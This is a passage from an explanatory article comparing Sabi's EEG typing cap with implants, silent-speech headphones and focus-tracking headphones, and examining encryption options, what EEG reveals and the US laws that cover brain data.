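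Sabi could then truthfully say that its model helps predict keystrokes. The claim would mean much more if the gain were ten or twenty points, but Sabi has not published the figure. Even a large gain would leave a practical problem, because someone who is typing can already enter text with the keyboard. To use the cap without a keyboard, the wearer would have to plan or imagine the movements without making them.

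### Implants

The strongest evidence that a computer can transcribe inner speech comes from the Stanford implant study by Kunz and colleagues. Besides the seven-word tests, the team decoded whole sentences that participants only imagined saying. Wearable Technologies' *New Brain Implant Decodes A Person's 'Inner Monologue'* quotes Kunz as saying accuracy reached 74% with a vocabulary of 125,000 words. All four participants already used their implants to communicate.

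With needle electrodes in the cortex, about one word in four was wrong in the best case. Sabi says it decodes neural signals "with a fidelity once reserved for implants". For that to be true of inner speech with a large vocabulary, the cap would have to match this error rate from outside the skull.

The implant also sometimes picked up inner speech that a participant hadn't meant to share. The researchers tried two safeguards. The first made the decoder ignore inner speech and respond only to attempted speech. This worked, but attempting to speak is more tiring for users. The second kept the decoder inactive until the user thought a password, "Chitty Chitty Bang Bang", which the team chose because it is easy to recognise and rarely comes up in conversation.

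A password could help Sabi keep its promise to transcribe only deliberate language. Detecting one long, distinctive phrase is much easier than transcribing free text, though the cap would still have to recognise the phrase reliably from EEG.

Implants do much better when users attempt a movement. The 2023 study that reached 62 words a minute with attempted speech had a word error rate of 23.8% with a large vocabulary. Later systems have reduced that rate considerably. The Next Web mentions a man with ALS who can work full-time because an implant decodes his attempted speech almost perfectly. The implant's word error rate stayed below 5% over 248 hours of conversation, and he later averaged about 56 words a minute in everyday use.

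In September 2026, a group led by Edward Chang reported that two severely paralysed people had used implants to communicate through an avatar with both words and gestures, according to Hindustan Times' *A new device lets severely paralysed patients communicate more effectively* (2026).

The implant most similar to Brain2Qwerty also decodes typing. *Restoring rapid natural bimanual typing with a neuroprosthesis after paralysis* (2026) reports on two people, one with ALS and one with a spinal cord injury, who tried to move their fingers as if typing on a QWERTY keyboard. The faster participant reached 110 characters, or 22 words, a minute with a word error rate of 1.6%. According to Nature Asia's *Developing a typing device for patients with paralysis* (2026), the researchers see the device as a more familiar and easier-to-learn alternative to the eye-tracking systems many paralysed people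 use now.

This implant needed as few as 30 sentences for calibration, while the second version of Brain2Qwerty had about 2,400 from each volunteer and still got 39% of the words wrong. The implant's language model was also much simpler and used only short sequences, so most of the difference must come from signal quality. The implant also worked for people who could no longer type, while Meta's volunteers were healthy and actually moved their fingers.

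### Silent speech by radio

On 1 December 2026 Tacit presented its prototype headphones, which detect mouthed words without measuring brain activity. A radio signal passes through the head from one ear to the other, and the tongue, lips and jaw distort it as they move. TechSpot's *This startup is building headphones that allow you to talk to AI* (2026) describes how software matches the distortions to words and then revises any that don't make sense. Wilson, Tacit's chief technology officer, compares the method to working out the shape of a pool float from its shadow on the bottom of the pool.

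Tacit also has to collect its own training data, but its mouthed speech is much easier to label than inner speech would be for Sabi. About two dozen paid workers sit in phone booths in San Francisco and silently mouth passages from books such as *Dracula*. The text supplies the words, and the movements show when each word begins and ends. A worker who stops mouthing also leaves an obvious gap in the signal, unlike a volunteer whose mind wanders.

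The wearer of Tacit's device may not need to move her lips. During a demonstration, Tyler Benster, Tacit's chief executive, kept his mouth closed and moved only his tongue, and his words appeared on the screen. He has worked on the system for years and may be unusually good at using it, so a new customer might not do as well. But Tacit has shown someone producing text with its device, and Sabi has not yet publicly shown anyone doing this with its cap.

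Tacit is taking reservations for the headphones, which will cost $499 and are due in autumn 2027. Its product page gives no accuracy figure. Chris Harrison, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, told TechSpot that early silent-speech systems recognised only a short list of commands and never worked reliably. He said AI has changed this by filling in the gaps in a garbled signal. As with Brain2Qwerty, the software could fill a gap with words the wearer didn't say, so an independent test of Tacit should also measure how often this happens.

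Investors are taking silent speech seriously. Tacit has raised $93.5 million, compared with $50 million in Sabi's seed round. In January 2026 Apple bought Q.ai, an Israeli startup that reads tiny facial movements. Khosla Ventures has invested in both Tacit and Sabi, and Vinod Khosla told TechSpot that he "could easily see a billion people using" Tacit's technology. He has also cited a billion users when arguing for Sabi. An investor who backs both companies can profit if either succeeds, so his backing of Sabi is weak evidence that he expects EEG to beat radio.

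### The EEG headphones already on the market

Neurable, whose chief executive argues that AI can make noisy EEG useful, has been taking orders for its own headphones, the Neurable One, since October 2026. They also cost $499, according to Pero (2026) in *Neurable's Wireless Headphones Track How Close Your Brain Is to Burnout*. White (2026) reports in *Brain-sensing headphones know when your focus starts to drift* that they have 12 EEG sensors and mainly track focus and fatigue. They also give feedback on anxiety and estimate the wearer's "capacity", meaning how much longer she can concentrate before burning out (Pero, 2026), but they don't try to detect words.

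Because focus changes slowly, the software can average over a minute. That gives it 120 times as much signal as a thought word that lasts half a second, and reduces random noise by a factor of about 11. Cooper (2026), in *Neurable One review*, says the headphones helped him stay focused, perhaps partly because he knew they were monitoring him. A focus tracker can be useful even if its score is only roughly right, whereas a typing device has to get nearly every word right.

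### The systems side by side

In the table, the error rate for the first version of Brain2Qwerty is for characters, and most of the others are for words. One wrong letter makes a whole word wrong, so the word error rate is usually higher. The speeds aren't fully comparable either, because Brain2Qwerty's volunteers set the pace by typing and the system produced the text later. A dash marks a figure missing from the sources cited here.

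| System | Signal | What the user does | Speed | Error | Surgery | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabi's cap | EEG | Thinks the words | About 30 words a minute (target) | None published | No | Not on sale |
| Brain2Qwerty, first version | EEG | Types from memory | 30 words a minute by hand; no live text | 65% of characters | No | Research only |
| Brain2Qwerty, first version | MEG | Types from memory | 30 words a minute by hand; no live text | 29% of characters | No | Research only |
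| Brain2Qwerty, second version | MEG | Types sentences just heard | No live text | 39% of words | No | Research only |
| Stanford inner-speech implant | Needle electrodes | Imagines speaking | — | 26% of words at best | Yes | Research only |
| Speech implant of the man with ALS | Needle electrodes | Attempts to speak | About 56 words a minute | Under 5% of words | Yes | Clinical trial |
| Typing implant | Needle electrodes | Attempts to move fingers | Up to 22 words a minute | 1.6% of words | Yes | Clinical trial |
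| Tacit's headphones | Radio waves | Mouths words or moves the tongue | None published | None published | No | Reservations open; due autumn 2027 |
| Neurable One | EEG | Wears the headphones | Produces no text | Does not apply | No | Orders since October 2026 |

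## Who could read the brain data

Sabi says it encrypts wearers' brain signals before they go to the cloud, but it hasn't said who will hold the key. If Sabi holds it, the company can read every recording. The recordings would be sensitive even if the cap failed to turn inner speech into text, because EEG can help identify people and reveal fatigue or signs of illness. Several US states now protect brain data by law, though some of these laws apply only to companies much larger than Sabi.

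### What Sabi has promised

In April, New Atlas reported that Sabi encrypts users' data before sending it to the cloud, and that its model therefore learned from encrypted signals instead of raw ones. The second claim doesn't follow from the first, because Sabi could decrypt the data on arrival, as a web shop does with credit card numbers.

When Sabi launched BrainLLM in December, it promised "encrypted and local inference" for similar features in its devices. Inference means running a finished model to get an answer. If the model ran on the cap or the wearer's phone, her recordings would not have to reach Sabi, a clear improvement on the April plan. But the promise is about future devices and doesn't cover training. Sabi expects typing to improve as the system adapts to each wearer, so it still has a reason to want her recordings.

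As of early December, there was no public sign of a security audit or of a privacy policy for the cap's brain data.

Interaxon, the Canadian maker of the Muse headband for sleep and meditation, trained a brain foundation model on about 50,000 hours of its users' EEG without explicitly telling them, according to *Muse sleep band users weren't told their brain data was training AI* (Bradbury, 2026). Sabi reportedly has twice as much EEG from its volunteers. Interaxon had removed names and email addresses before training, and it changed its privacy policy after journalists from the magazine *Science* asked about it. The journalists also compared 57 companies that collect brain data. Only six explicitly ruled out selling the data, more than two-thirds allowed it to pass to a new owner if someone bought the company, and four had no privacy policy.

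### Four meanings of "encrypted"

Sabi's claim about training on encrypted signals could describe any of four methods, which differ in what the company itself can see.

The simplest option is encryption in transit. The wearer's phone and Sabi's server agree on a temporary key, the phone scrambles the EEG with it, and the server unscrambles the signal and runs the model on it. Someone listening in on the network can't read the EEG, but Sabi can. Sabi can also store the recordings in encrypted form and decrypt them whenever it trains a model. This method is standard and takes little computing power, and it is probably what Sabi meant in April.

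With protected hardware, the server decrypts the data only inside a sealed-off part of its chips. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) describes the steps for a chatbot. Before sending any data, the user's device requests proof of what software the server is running. The server's processor and graphics chip return a report signed with keys that the manufacturer burnt into them. The device compares a fingerprint of the server's software with one published in advance, and sends the data only if they match. If Sabi used this method, its staff could read the EEG only if the software had a way to let it out, so outsiders would need to inspect that software. Wearers would also have to trust the chip makers, and researchers with physical access to servers have extracted secrets from such chips.

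Homomorphic encryption allows arithmetic on data that stays encrypted. Suppose a model computes three times one EEG reading plus twice another, and the readings are 5 and 4 microvolts. The phone adds secret numbers, 70 and 31, and sends 75 and 35 to the server. The server computes 3 × 75 + 2 × 35 = 295. The phone then subtracts 3 × 70 + 2 × 31 = 272 and gets the right answer, 23, though the server never receives the original readings. In this toy version, the phone has to know the model's weights, 3 and 2. Real schemes avoid that and can also multiply encrypted numbers by each other, but they can do only a limited number of multiplications in a row before they need a slow repair step. Designers therefore keep encrypted networks shallow and replace many of the usual functions with simple polynomials.

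In the fourth method, Sabi would send its current model to the wearer's phone, which would train it on her recordings and return only the changes to the model's weights. Sabi would then average the changes from many wearers. *Revisiting Privacy Preservation in Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2026) points out that these changes can still reveal some of the training data. Sabi had its 100,000 hours of recordings before it had a product, so it probably didn't use this method for its existing model, but the method might suit future ones.

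| Method | Who can decrypt the EEG | What Sabi could see | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption in transit | The wearer's phone and Sabi | Everything | Staff or hackers can get at the recordings |
| Protected hardware | The sealed-off part of the chip | Nothing, if the software has no way to let data out | Flaws in the chips or the software |
| Homomorphic encryption | Whoever holds the key | Nothing, if only the wearer holds the key | Slow, above all in training |
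| Training on the phone | The wearer's phone | Changes to the model | The changes can reveal some of the data |

The difference also matters when a company receives a subpoena. Neurable, which makes the EEG headphones, has a privacy policy that allows it to use personal information to respond to subpoenas. A company can't hand over readable recordings if it can't decrypt them.

### What homomorphic encryption costs

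Computing on encrypted data has become fast enough for simple EEG tasks. *TopoCryptoEEG* (Zeng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks a person's identity from EEG. The user's device encrypts the signal and keeps the key, the server does the remaining computation on the encrypted data, and the device decrypts the resulting score. The encrypted computation takes 1 to 2 seconds on an ordinary processor and about 14 milliseconds on a graphics chip.

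At 30 words a minute, each word takes two seconds, so a graphics chip would be fast enough for a word decoder as simple as this identity check. But a system that writes sentences, such as Brain2Qwerty, needs a much larger neural network.

Training a model on encrypted data is harder. *Privacy-Preserving Covert Communication Using Encrypted Wearable Gesture Recognition* (2026) reports that a network for recognising hand gestures took about 100 times longer to train on encrypted data, with a powerful graphics card. If Sabi's model normally took a week to train, the encrypted version would take almost two years at that rate. Once trained, the gesture network took only about 46 milliseconds per gesture on a small embedded computer.

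Training on many people's data is also harder because ordinary homomorphic schemes can combine only numbers encrypted with the same key. Sabi would need a more complicated scheme to train one model on recordings from its roughly 100 volunteers if each had her own key, while holding a single key for everyone would let the company decrypt all the recordings. Sabi is therefore unlikely to have trained its model on homomorphically encrypted data. If it did, that would be a notable achievement, and the company would have good reason to publish it.

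Encryption also doesn't protect what the answers give away. Zeng and colleagues demonstrate this with an older kind of identity check, in which the user's device turns the EEG into 32 numbers, q, before encrypting them. The server compares them with the 32 stored numbers of the person she claims to be, t, and returns a score. In simplified form, the score is

S = |q − t|² − τ = |q|² − 2q·t + |t|² − τ,

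where τ is the threshold for a match. An attacker who controls the device knows q and S. When she subtracts one score from another, the unknown |t|² and τ cancel, which leaves a simple linear equation for the 32 numbers in t. Thirty-two such equations are enough to solve for all of them, and she can get those from 33 attempts. In all 131 simulated attacks, 33 attempts gave enough equations, and the average error in the stolen numbers was below 0.2%. TopoCryptoEEG blocks this attack by also computing q under encryption, so that the attacker never sees it.

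The most revealing output of Sabi's cap is the text itself. If the user's phone decoded "I will be ten minutes late" from the cap's signals and sent it to an AI agent in the cloud, the agent's operator could read it. The beanie in Sabi's job listings also has cameras and microphones, and a promise about brain data may not cover their recordings. A thought password like the one the Stanford team gave its implant users could stop the cap from typing private thoughts, but it would not stop the cap from recording EEG.

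Hackers could also attack the device or its software directly. A group of security researchers found over 300 vulnerabilities in BCI software in 2022, according to *Hitting a NERVE with attacks on AI-powered brain-computer interfaces* (Madhavapeddy, 2026).

### What EEG reveals besides words

Gomasta and Chhaglani (2026), in *NeuroPriv*, tested what an eavesdropper could learn from a few summary numbers about a person's EEG, without the full recording. They used EEGMAT, a public dataset of 36 people who rested or did mental arithmetic. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average accuracy across categories. The last column shows the results after they trained a filter to remove personal information.

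| What the program inferred | Original features | Filtered features |
|---|---|---|
| Mental state | 78.8% | 78.1% |
| Gender | 85.8% | 56.3% |
| Age group | 78.9% | 46.7% |
| Identity | 69.2% | 20.6% |

With 36 people, guessing would identify the right person about 3% of the time, so even the filtered features revealed a lot. But the figures may overstate the risk. Each person in EEGMAT took part in only one session, and a program could recognise that session by the exact position of the cap or the quality of the contacts, much as the decoder in the watermelon experiment recognised the time of the recording. A program that recognises a person can also get her gender and age right, even if it couldn't work them out from a stranger's EEG.

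Recognising someone from EEG recorded on another day is a better test. *Riemannian Suppression of Cross-Session Identity Leakage in Motor-Imagery EEG* (2026) examines this on two public datasets and proposes a defence. The defence works only against attackers who use one mathematical summary of the signal, and others keep a substantial ability to identify people. Removing names from EEG, as Interaxon did, is therefore not enough to make it anonymous, and people can't replace their brain rhythms as they would a stolen password.

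Products such as the Neurable One already track attention and fatigue. Employers are also interested in this data. Scientific American reports that train conductors on the Beijing–Shanghai line wear brain sensors throughout the working day.

EEG can also contain medical information. Doctors have long used it to diagnose epilepsy, and Zeng and colleagues cite research systems for detecting seizures, depression, dyslexia or a tendency to alcohol dependence. These systems may work poorly outside the laboratory, but an insurer or employer could misuse a wrong prediction just as easily.

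*E-MagDiP* (2026) lists PINs, bank details and romantic attractions among the information researchers have tried to uncover with EEG. A computer can search for a PIN without reading the person's thoughts. It shows a series of digits and looks for the P300, a brain signal that occurs when the person recognises one and that flash spellers also use.

Such an attack requires a record of what the wearer was looking at and when. Most EEG headsets can't record that on their own, but the cameras in Sabi's planned beanie could. In principle, Sabi could check whether a face or a product on a shelf set off a response. There is no evidence that it plans to, and single responses are hard to detect. Detecting one would still be easier than transcribing a sentence of inner speech, because the cameras would supply the timing that inner speech lacks.

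A filter like the one in *NeuroPriv* might help, since it removed much of the personal information while lowering accuracy on the intended task by less than one percentage point. Sun and colleagues argue more generally that a BCI should keep only the information its task requires. To protect the wearer from the company, the filter would have to run on her own device. It would also be harder to design for typing, which needs far more detail than telling arithmetic from rest.

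### Which laws would bind Sabi

The rule that most clearly applies to Sabi today is the general US ban on misleading customers, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces. In 2020 the FTC accused Zoom of advertising end-to-end encryption for video meetings while holding keys that could unlock them, and Zoom settled. If Sabi promised buyers encryption but held the keys, the FTC's case would depend on exactly what Sabi had led them to expect.

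California extended its privacy law to brain data in 2024 (CalMatters, *Would you trust your boss with data about your brain?*, 2026). Colorado had done so a few months earlier, and Montana and Connecticut followed in 2025. The laws define neural data differently and set different minimum sizes for the companies they cover.

| Law | Main rule | Would it bind Sabi? |
|---|---|---|
| FTC Act (federal) | No misleading claims to consumers | Yes |
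| California, privacy law as amended in 2024 | Consumers can limit some uses of their neural data | Only above a size threshold, such as annual revenue of about $26.6 million |
| Colorado, privacy law as amended in 2024 | Consent, but only for neural data used to identify people | Probably not for typing, and only with many customers in the state |
| Montana, since October 2025 | Express consent to collect and share data | Probably, once it has customers there |
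| Connecticut, since July 2026 | Consent to process data from the brain and spinal cord | Yes, once it does business there; no minimum number of customers |
| Washington, health-data law of 2023 | Consent to collect or share health data beyond what a service needs | Probably, once it has customers there |

California's law may be one of the last to apply to Sabi, even though the company is based there, because the $50 million it raised from investors isn't revenue. Connecticut's law could apply much sooner. Washington's law defines health data broadly, though it doesn't mention neural data. Neurable's *Terms of Service* classify EEG as consumer health data and refer to a separate policy for it. Sabi would probably need such a policy too.

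On 30 September 2026, California also adopted Assembly Bill 1883, which restricts workplace surveillance that uses AI to infer emotions or collect data from the nervous system, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). The law is aimed at employers, so it would affect Sabi mainly through its customers. A firm that gave its staff caps for silent typing would have to be careful about also receiving their fatigue scores.

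U.S. Senators Chuck Schumer, Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey asked the FTC to investigate how neurotechnology companies handle brain data, ZME Science reports. In September 2025, they followed with the MIND Act, a bill that would have the FTC study the issue and recommend rules but would not itself set rules for companies like Sabi.

UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. The recommendation is for governments to protect mental privacy and require informed consent, but it isn't binding on them or on companies.

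Whether US law treats a product as a medical device depends on its intended use, which regulators judge largely by the maker's claims. A cap for healthy people who want to type silently is probably not a medical device. If Sabi marketed the same cap to help paralysed people communicate, it probably would be, and Sabi would have to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it was safe and worked. The FDA also leaves most low-risk wellness products alone if their makers make no claims about disease. Open Knowledge Foundation's *The neurotech booth at RightsCon that never happened* (2026) found that the makers of most of the consumer devices it catalogued avoid medical language. No regulator is therefore likely to check whether a typing cap works before it goes on sale.

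The US health privacy law, HIPAA, wouldn't normally cover the cap either, because it applies to doctors, hospitals, insurers and the firms that work for them.

### The six people in BrainLLM

Visitors to the BrainLLM site can ask questions about recordings of six people, and there is no public account of what those six agreed to. A volunteer in an ordinary experiment might consent to a study of how the brain responds to pictures, knowing roughly what the researchers wanted to find out. But nobody can tell her in advance everything that strangers will ask on a website, which may include whether she was indoors or whether she seems depressed.

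BrainLLM may be unable to answer the second question from EEG but could produce an answer anyway. If friends or colleagues know who the six are, a false answer about someone's mental health could hurt that person as much as a true one. Sabi could reduce this risk by blocking questions about health and other private matters.

Publishing the signals would be riskier than publishing answers, because anyone with another recording of the same person could try to match the two recordings. Answers in words also reveal much less than the exact scores in Zeng and colleagues' attack, although a visitor could learn more by asking many similar questions.

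The six should also know that if they changed their minds, Sabi could take their recordings off the site within minutes. But if Sabi had also trained a model on the recordings, their influence on the model would remain, and Bradbury notes that removing it is extremely difficult.

US rules on research with human subjects may not do much to protect Sabi's research subjects. The rules mainly cover federally funded research and studies for FDA approval, and Sabi's known funding is private. Kristen Mathews, a privacy lawyer whose comments appear in Cooley's *As Scientists Show They Can Read Inner Speech* (2025), says HIPAA doesn't always protect neural data, even in academic studies. She wants clearer consent standards.

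### Whether brain data needs its own law

People who want special protection for brain data argue that EEG differs from most personal data because a person can't choose what it contains. Someone who writes a message with an EEG cap chooses the words, but may also reveal that she is exhausted without knowing it. Better software may extract more from the same recording ten years later. *Scientific American* calls for individuals to have the power to "shutter" this view into their inner selves.

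Chile has gone furthest in this direction. It amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity, and in August 2023 its Supreme Court ordered the US company Emotiv to delete its recordings of Guido Girardi, a former senator who had filed a complaint about its headset. Open Forum's *Your brain for sale* calls this the world's first ruling on commercial brain data.

The argument for relying on general privacy law is that the risk comes from what a company infers about people and how it uses those inferences, whatever the sensor. IBM's *Promoting the Responsible Advancement of Neurotechnology* (2021) says that some BCIs raise few or no privacy issues, and that a person who moves a cursor with one might reveal no more than someone using a mouse. A company can also use a cap wearer's heart rate or a camera to infer that she is tired. California's definition of neural data excludes anything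 a company infers from non-neural information, so the same conclusion about the same person could be protected differently depending on the sensor.

Tacit's headphones detect silent speech by tracking mouth movements, so their output probably isn't neural data under any of the four state laws. But a private message is just as sensitive when someone mouths it as when they think it, and Tacit's device is far more likely than Sabi's cap to get the words right.

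This is a good argument for writing laws about inferences and uses as well as sensors, but a weaker argument that existing law is enough, since only six of the 57 companies in the *Science* investigation had ruled out selling their users' brain data. *All the World's Neural Data, No Common Rule* (2026), an advisory by the US law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, also concludes that existing laws and terms of service are struggling to keep up. A general rule requiring companies to get consent before training AI on recordings of people's bodies would have covered Muse's users, and would also cover Sabi's cap and Tacit's headphones.
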